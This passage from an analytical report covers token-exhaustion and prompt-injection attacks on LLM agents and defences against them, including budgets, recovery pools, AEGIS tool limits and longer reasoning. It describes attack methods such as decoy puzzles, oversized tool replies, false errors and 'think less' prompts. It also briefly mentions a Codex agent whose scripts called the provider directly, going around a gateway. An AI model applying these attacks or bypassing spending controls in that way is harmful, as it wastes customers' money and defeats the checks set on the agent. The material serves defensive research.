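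5. **A separate pool pays for recovery.** If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host freezes it and checks which actions really took effect, so that the agent doesn't issue the same refund twice. It then gives the agent a fresh context made from verified facts and lets it try again. The tokens for this come from a pool that the whole job shares and that nothing can refill.

The gateway accounts for every token in the overall cap, H. At any moment, H equals the tokens already used, plus those set aside for calls in progress, plus the unspent tokens in the subtasks' budgets, the general pool and the recovery pool. A call only moves tokens between these categories, so the total used can't exceed H as long as no call uses more than the gateway set aside for it. In the tests, the recovery pool was 10% of H, and the host allowed at most three recovery attempts per job.

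The budget has to be larger than a subtask's normal consumption, because the gateway reserves tokens that the model may not use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls, each reading 5,000 tokens and writing 1,000, and a response may be up to 16,000 tokens long. The subtask uses 18,000 tokens in total. But before the third call it has used 12,000, and the gateway has to reserve another 21,000. The subtask therefore needs a budget of 33,000, and an attacker who controls a tool reply could waste the spare 15,000.

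Chen and colleagues estimate the budgets from normal runs. For each training task, they take the subtask that needed the most tokens, then find the level that covers 95% of the tasks. They test this method on tasks they had left out and adjust the level for the errors they find. When a subtask begins, the host takes the larger of this adjusted level and the number of tokens the subtask's first call needs, then adds 2%.

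The adjustment needs at least 19 training tasks by the paper's formula. One of the five areas had only three training tasks, and the paper doesn't explain how it got a budget. That area supplied just 3 of the 127 test tasks, so it hardly affects the overall results. The requirement matters more for a business adding a new type of job, which would first have to collect normal runs separately for each model it uses.

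### Honest tasks and attacks in the tests

The test tasks came from a benchmark of customer-service work for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks, and from a small artificial set. Chen and colleagues compared their full system with an agent that divided tasks into subtasks in the same way but had no budgets or checks. They used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Without an attack, the defence had little effect on overall task completion or token use. Both Qwen agents completed 76% of the tasks, and the defended one used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek, the defended agent completed 86% of the tasks and the undefended one 83%, and the defended one used 1.4% fewer tokens. In individual areas, the defended agent's success rate ranged from 10 percentage points higher to 5 points lower, but a 10-point difference in the airline set is only two tasks. The tasks were fairly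 predictable, so the results don't show how the budgets would affect an agent doing open-ended research or programming.

The researchers then simulated three attacks. They added up to four blocks of irrelevant text to the agent's context, put one oversized block into a tool's reply, or replaced up to four tool calls with false timeout errors. These are the Qwen results at the highest level of each attack:

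| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Share of the added tokens removed | Tasks completed, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | – | 76%, 76% |
| Context growth | 274,700 | 212,800 | 65% | 57%, 43% |
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 96% | 3 points lower when defended |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 30% | 43%, 48% |

The fourth column measures each agent's increase against its own consumption without an attack. The defence worked best on oversized output, probably because one huge reply is easy to recognise and leave out of the fresh context. Under that attack, DeepSeek used about 720,000 tokens without the defence and 186,000 with it. With context growth and false errors, the defended DeepSeek agent used fewer tokens but completed fewer tasks at the highest level.

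Even the undefended agent's consumption rose only about 1.5-fold under context growth, 5-fold under oversized output and 1.2-fold under false errors. Zhou and colleagues' tool server raised output at least 65-fold, and OverServe kept an agent making calls until the agent reached its limit. Four false errors are a mild test compared with these attacks. Bounded Autonomy's overall cap would still limit the loss from a longer loop, but the tests don't show how many tasks the agent would then complete.

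The recovery pool was essential. When Chen and colleagues switched it off, the defended Qwen agent's task completion rate, averaged over all levels of attack, fell from 58% to 21% under context growth, from 64% to 23% under oversized output and from 55% to 31% under false errors. When the agent had budgets but no recovery pool, one oversized reply per task was enough to cut its success rate from 76% to 23%, which is the clearest measurement of how a limit can become a way to deny service.

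Recovery used only 19% to 39% of the tokens in the pool, so running out wasn't the usual reason for failure. Many subtasks failed again for the same reason. A fresh context removes padded text, but it can't repair a tool that keeps returning errors. After false errors, 59% of the subtasks that entered recovery eventually succeeded, compared with 81% after oversized output.

### What the host has to be able to trust

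The guarantee on total spending holds even if an attacker controls tool replies, documents and error messages, as long as the attacker does not control the host, the gateway or the records that the host uses to check progress. It also requires the model's provider to count tokens correctly and enforce the maximum output. If a call uses more than the gateway set aside, the host stops the job, but the guarantee no longer applies to that job.

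The agent must also have no other way to reach a paid service. The Codex session that wrote its own scripts would have failed this condition, because its calls went straight to the provider. A gateway would have helped only if the key had been stored somewhere the agent couldn't read. Providers could also help by letting customers set a firm spending limit on each key.

Checking progress may be the hardest requirement to meet. A database can show whether a refund was made, but not whether an agent has understood a bug or found the best sources for a report. A business could still give such tasks an overall budget and a recovery pool, though it would have less evidence for deciding whether to give more tokens to an agent that has run out.

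### Limits on the tools themselves

A token budget doesn't measure the work done inside a tool. A request for 1,000 high-resolution images takes only a few tokens to write, but could overload the server that produces them. AEGIS deals with this problem for agents that use many tools through MCP. Priya and colleagues cite a study by the security company EnkryptAI, which found that 15% of 1,000 MCP servers were vulnerable to exhaustion, in some cases by a single request.

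An administrator could set a maximum for every tool by hand, but different tools use different names for the same thing. One may call the number of results "limit", another "maxResults" and a third "count". AEGIS prepares common rules in advance:

1. A language model reads each tool's description. It identifies the kind of data involved, whether the tool retrieves, changes or deletes that data, and which settings could cause excessive work.
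2. It translates those settings into a shared vocabulary, which Priya and colleagues derived from 56 widely used MCP servers with 937 tools. A program checks the result for errors.
3. AEGIS tests each server with larger and larger values, and with different numbers of users at once. For each setting, it chooses the highest value at which the share of failed requests stays acceptable.
4. When an agent calls a tool, a gateway compares the request with these limits and rejects it if it asks for too much.

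The load tests can take from a few hours to several days per server, but the language model runs in advance, so it doesn't slow down each call. Administrators can then write a single rule, such as one about the number of images, and apply it to every image tool.

These limits keep a server running but don't necessarily keep the bill low. A server may be able to produce 100 images at a time and charge for every one. If AEGIS hasn't yet analysed a tool, its gateway lets calls to it through unchecked, so an attacker who can add a new tool may escape the limits. AEGIS also checks each request separately and isn't designed to stop large numbers of small ones. OverServe's status tool would pass every check because each request to it is small.

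## Whether more inference-time computing widens the exposure

Kumar and colleagues conclude from their OverThink tests that newer reasoning models are more vulnerable than older ones, because they write more reasoning under attack and each token costs more. A more general argument points the same way:

1. AI systems use more tokens per task than they used to.
2. The number of tokens depends on the input, so anyone who controls part of the input can raise it.
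3. A growing share of the input comes from people other than the user.
4. Providers and businesses raise their limits so that long tasks can finish.
5. Therefore, a single planted input can waste more than before.

"Wider exposure" could mean that more systems are open to attack. This follows if consumption depends on the input and strangers write some of that input (premises 2 and 3). It could also mean that each attack causes a larger loss, which depends on how much the input affects consumption, how high the limits are (premises 2 and 4), and the price of a token. Or it could mean that attacks succeed more often. None of the premises supports this, because a model with a large allowance can still ignore a planted puzzle. Higher normal consumption (premise 1) matters mainly because it gives providers and businesses a reason to raise their limits.

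### Tokens per task

Token use rises most sharply when a business replaces a chatbot with an agent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a short reasoning question about code. Most of these tokens were input that the agent reread at every step. Repairing a software project is a much bigger job than answering a question, so the ratios don't show that the same job now takes more tokens.

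There is less evidence of a steady rise in token use for the same job. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were accurate at low cost, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on problems that all eight solved and on problems that all eight failed, so the differences seem to come from the models' behavior. The models that used fewer tokens viewed and edited the same files less often.

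Results from direct attacks are also mixed. Given ReasoningBomb's puzzles, GPT-5.5 produced less than half as many tokens as the older GPT-5, while other 2026 models produced far more. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 may have been tested on different puzzles.

People are also giving AI systems more work. According to Cross's figures, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on tokens nearly quadrupled in the summer of 2026. The increase could come from more tasks, longer tasks or both.

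### How far the input controls consumption

In the coding tests, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. Human judgements of difficulty predicted token use only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. About 11% of the problems that experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

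The agents could not predict their own token consumption well either. When Bai and colleagues let them inspect each problem and estimate the tokens they would need, the estimates were usually too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the real figures. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), however, reports that a cheap preliminary test can predict the cost of a new coding task, and that describing the task more carefully can substantially reduce consumption in some cases.

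Token use also varies between runs on the same input. Across four runs on the same problem, the largest used about twice as many tokens as the smallest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. An attack that added 50% to an agent's total could therefore look like normal variation. The extra tokens in larger runs seldom improved results. Accuracy rose slightly from the smallest run to the next, then levelled off.

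An attacker also benefits if an agent keeps working on a task it can't solve. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the problems every model failed than on those every model solved. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the difference was under 500,000. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task. The failed problems were probably harder, so some of the extra work may have been reasonable. Still, the gap between models suggests that developers could reduce this waste.

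Newer models may also adjust their effort to the difficulty of a task. This reduces normal computing use, but Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo the savings a system makes on easy inputs. Suppose a model normally writes 4,000 tokens and has a limit of 128,000. If adjusting its effort cuts its normal output to 1,000 tokens, the largest possible amplification factor rises from 32 to 128, but the largest possible waste rises only from 124,000 tokens to 127,000. The fourfold rise in the factor therefore overstates how much more an attacker can waste.

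Adjusting effort reduces the loss from an attack only if the model also recognises that a planted puzzle isn't worth solving. A model that correctly judges that the puzzle needs a lot of work, and so reasons for longer, is doing what the attacker wants.

### More room for other people's text

The evidence that strangers write a growing share of the input is mostly indirect. Bai and colleagues counted input tokens but didn't separate strangers' text from the rest, and most of the input was text that the agent had already read. Agents clearly read more of other people's text than chatbots do, but the size of the difference across all the systems in use is unknown.

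Models can now take in more of such text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, accepted up to 200,000 tokens of input, according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context of 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name. Newer Claude models accept a million, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same per-token price for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000.

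Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, so the older limit of 200,000 tokens would fit about 80 pages and a million tokens would fit 400. If one page in 10,000 contained a decoy, an agent would have a 0.8% chance of encountering one in 80 random pages and a 3.9% chance in 400. More tasks would therefore be exposed to a decoy, although it would be no more effective once the agent had read it.

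Agents can also divide the reading among themselves, and each one that reads outside material gives an attacker another chance to attack. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

### Which limits have risen

The limit on a single response has hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 128,000 tokens in early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has the same maximum, so an attack on one of its responses can't waste more tokens. It can waste more money, because 128,000 output tokens cost $1.92 at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's price of $15 per million and $6.40 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million.

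The exposure has grown because contexts are larger and agents take more steps. Reading 200,000 tokens once cost $0.60 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reading a million tokens once costs $10 on GPT-6 Astra, or $1 if all of them come from the cache. An agent that works for days may read its context hundreds of times.

These are the providers' maximums, and a business can set lower limits, as described in the previous section. For a particular business, premise 4 depends on whether it raised its own limits when it adopted longer tasks. A company that moved to a model with a million-token context but kept a $5 limit per task has not increased its largest possible loss per task, provided the limit stops the agent.

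### OverThink's comparison of generations

Kumar and colleagues tested the conclusion more directly by using decoys on older and newer models. Under attack, OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) wrote 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 (August 2025) wrote about 3,600, a 1.7-fold increase that the paper reports as 1.3-fold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,710 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) wrote 3,900, a 2.3-fold increase, as the paper reports.

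These are total counts under attack, so they include the reasoning that each model would have written anyway. For the OpenAI pair, this makes no difference on FreshQA, the question set that the figures come from, because both models normally wrote about 560 tokens. GPT-5's reasoning grew 6.4-fold there and o3-mini's 3.9-fold. The paper's larger test also covers other question sets, and they give a different picture. These are the reasoning tokens that the same kind of general decoy text added:

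| Questions | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 6,580 | 1,620 | 3,050 |
| SQuAD | 7,280 | 4,760 | 2,790 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 6,410 | 4,270 | 4,740 |
| MuSR, object placement | 6,600 | 3,590 | 3,690 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 6,360 | 3,490 | 5,040 |
| Average of the five | 6,650 | 3,550 | 3,860 |

On average, the decoy added only 9% more tokens to GPT-5's reasoning than to o3-mini's, and on SQuAD it added far fewer. The older o1 was the worst affected on every dataset. Much of the apparent trend therefore comes from starting with o3-mini, which was also a smaller model. Comparing o1 with GPT-5 would show a fall of about 42%.

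However, a fixed decoy may understate what an attacker could do to a newer model. The tailored text described earlier drew nearly four times as many reasoning tokens from GPT-5 on FreshQA. The table shows how the models responded to one kind of text, which may have worked better on some models than on others.

The Claude comparison is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many tokens Fable 5 normally writes. A model that reasons more on every question would write more under attack even if it ignored the decoy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally wrote 340 tokens on FreshQA, so the attack added 1,370 and increased its reasoning fivefold. If Fable 5 normally wrote more than about 780 tokens, its reasoning grew by a smaller factor than 3.7 Sonnet's. If it normally wrote more than 2,530, the attack also added fewer tokens.

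### What those tokens cost

Anthropic's prices rose 3.3-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 at launch, from $3 to $10 per million input tokens and from $15 to $50 per million output tokens. The paper says that Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much per token as Claude 3.7, but it compares Fable 5's output price with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's input price.

The paper's OpenAI comparison does use two output prices. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025), a news article, gives $4.40 for o3-mini, and *OpenAI API Pricing*, a comparison site's price table, gives $10 for GPT-5. At the correct prices, the reasoning in each attacked response would cost:

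| Model | Reasoning tokens under attack | Output price per million | Cost of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2,180 | $4.40 | 1.0 cent |
| GPT-5 | 3,610 | $10 | 3.6 cents |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,710 | $15 | 2.6 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,900 | $50 | 19.5 cents |

With corrected prices, the cost rose 3.8-fold for the OpenAI pair and 7.6-fold for the Claude pair. The paper's mismatched prices would have made the Claude increase 38-fold. Customers who moved to these newer models still faced a substantial rise, and in the Claude pair the higher price contributed more to it than the longer reasoning did.

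That price rise partly reflects a move from Anthropic's Sonnet line, which included Claude 3.7, to the more expensive Fable line. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $10 per million output tokens, a third less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. In the Opus line, the output price has fallen from $75 for Opus 4 to $20 for Opus 5.5. The same problem affects the paper's statement that output prices rose 180-fold from GPT-3.5, at $1.50, to GPT-5.5 Pro, a premium model priced at $270. OpenAI lists its more ordinary GPT-6 Sol at $10, about seven times the GPT-3.5 price.

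The price of a given level of ability can also fall quickly. Anthropic lists scores for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on 11 benchmarks. Opus 5.5 did better on ten. The remaining benchmark has two scores, and Opus 5.5 was slightly behind on one and ahead on the other. Opus 5.5 costs 60% less per token, so if a business switched to it and a decoy added the same number of tokens as before, each attack would cost the business 60% less. The scores don't show how many tokens each model used, so the saving on a whole task could be larger or smaller.

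Rereading cached text has become cheaper for agents, even on the most expensive models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's discount of up to 90% lowered the price of cached input to $0.30 per million tokens, and the price on Fable 5.2 is $0.20. Anthropic's discount on Fable 5.1 is 97.5%. In the earlier example of a 20-step agent with an input price of $5, a discount of that size would reduce the input cost from $0.57 to $0.36. Padded tool replies therefore cost less to keep in context during a long task, although the first read still costs more.

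Falling prices protect a business only if it keeps using models of roughly the same ability. A business that moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 now pays $40 per million output tokens instead of $15, and probably gives the agent longer jobs. Its possible loss per attack has therefore grown, although the increase may be small compared with the better model's value to the business.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

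More computing could also make attacks less likely to succeed. This was the main result of Zaremba and colleagues, apart from nerd sniping. They lengthened the reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini without training the models against the attacks or telling them what to expect.

In one test, the models answered factual questions using web pages that contained inserted instructions to reply with a particular word. As the models reasoned longer, the success rate of these indirect prompt injections fell to zero in most settings. In another test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between differed little.

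The protection from longer reasoning had several exceptions. More reasoning gave little help when a rule was ambiguous, because an automated attacker could often rephrase a harmful request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rule. An attacker could also shorten the reasoning first with a "think less" prompt, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

Some attacks became more successful when models reasoned a little more, then less successful as reasoning increased further. For example, an attacker who wants a model to multiply the correct answer to a mathematics problem by seven needs the model to solve the problem. A decoy puzzle has the same requirement. A model that can barely reason can't waste much computing on a long calculation, so the attack depends partly on the model's ability to reason at length.

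Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in 12 open models. They controlled reasoning length by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or by adding a word that prompted the model to continue. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions planted in its input when it had 100 reasoning tokens, and about 75% when it had 16,000. The prompt had told the model not to follow such instructions, and longer reasoning seems to have helped it apply that rule. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

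These tests judged the model's final answer, which is a poor measure of success for an overthinking attack. A model might work through a planted puzzle for 7,000 tokens, leave it out of the answer, and still count as having resisted. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the planted instruction had affected the reasoning itself. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

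Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for something unwanted to appear. If the chance is p for each token, the chance of at least one such token in a trace of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

This second measure is more relevant to cost, but it overstates the problem because a model can mention a planted instruction in its reasoning, reject it and move on within a few dozen tokens. A better test would count how many tokens the model used on the instruction. Wu and colleagues also note that hiding the reasoning protects less when a model can call tools while it reasons, since the model may act on an instruction before it answers.

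### Why images are harder to resist

Longer reasoning helped less against images altered to mislead a model. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that such images made a version of o1 that could read images give the wrong label 46% of the time, and that this fell only to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from extra reasoning only if it can still understand the altered input well enough to follow its instructions. In one experiment, they told three models to ignore writing in a picture, then searched for pixel changes that would make the models repeat it. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most training against altered images. It made no clear difference for a moderately trained model and didn't protect the one without such training. Similarly, an open reasoning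 model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers retrained the part that processes images.

Their attacks were meant to change answers rather than waste computing. But the finding suggests that developers can't rely on longer reasoning alone to protect agents that work from screenshots. They may first have to train the models on altered images.

### When the defence adds to the bill

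Longer reasoning uses the same resource that an energy-latency attack is meant to waste. If a service makes its model reason longer whenever an input looks suspicious, an attacker doesn't need the puzzle and can plant text that merely looks suspicious. The service then spends computation on the extra checking, whatever the model concludes.

Whether the defence saves tokens overall depends on how common the attacks are and how many tokens each one wastes. Suppose that 1% of requests contain a decoy, and that a successful decoy adds 7,000 reasoning tokens. If longer reasoning cuts the decoys' success rate from 90% to 30%, it saves an average of 42 tokens per request. But if the service flags 2% of requests, made up of the attacks and an equal number of legitimate ones, and adds 3,500 reasoning tokens to each, the checking uses an average of 70 tokens per request, more than it saves.

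The result changes if the attack is a tool loop that adds 57,000 tokens, as in the tool-server tests on Mistral Large. The same checks would then save an average of 342 tokens per request and still use only 70. They could also be worthwhile against ordinary prompt injection, where a successful attack might expose private data, a far greater loss than the tokens used for reasoning.

A strict limit on reasoning reduces how much computing a decoy can waste, but may leave the model without enough reasoning to recognise other planted instructions. QwQ-32B followed roughly two-thirds of such instructions when it had only 100 tokens to reason with. A business that cuts its reasoning limit to save money therefore needs to test whether its agent has become easier to mislead.
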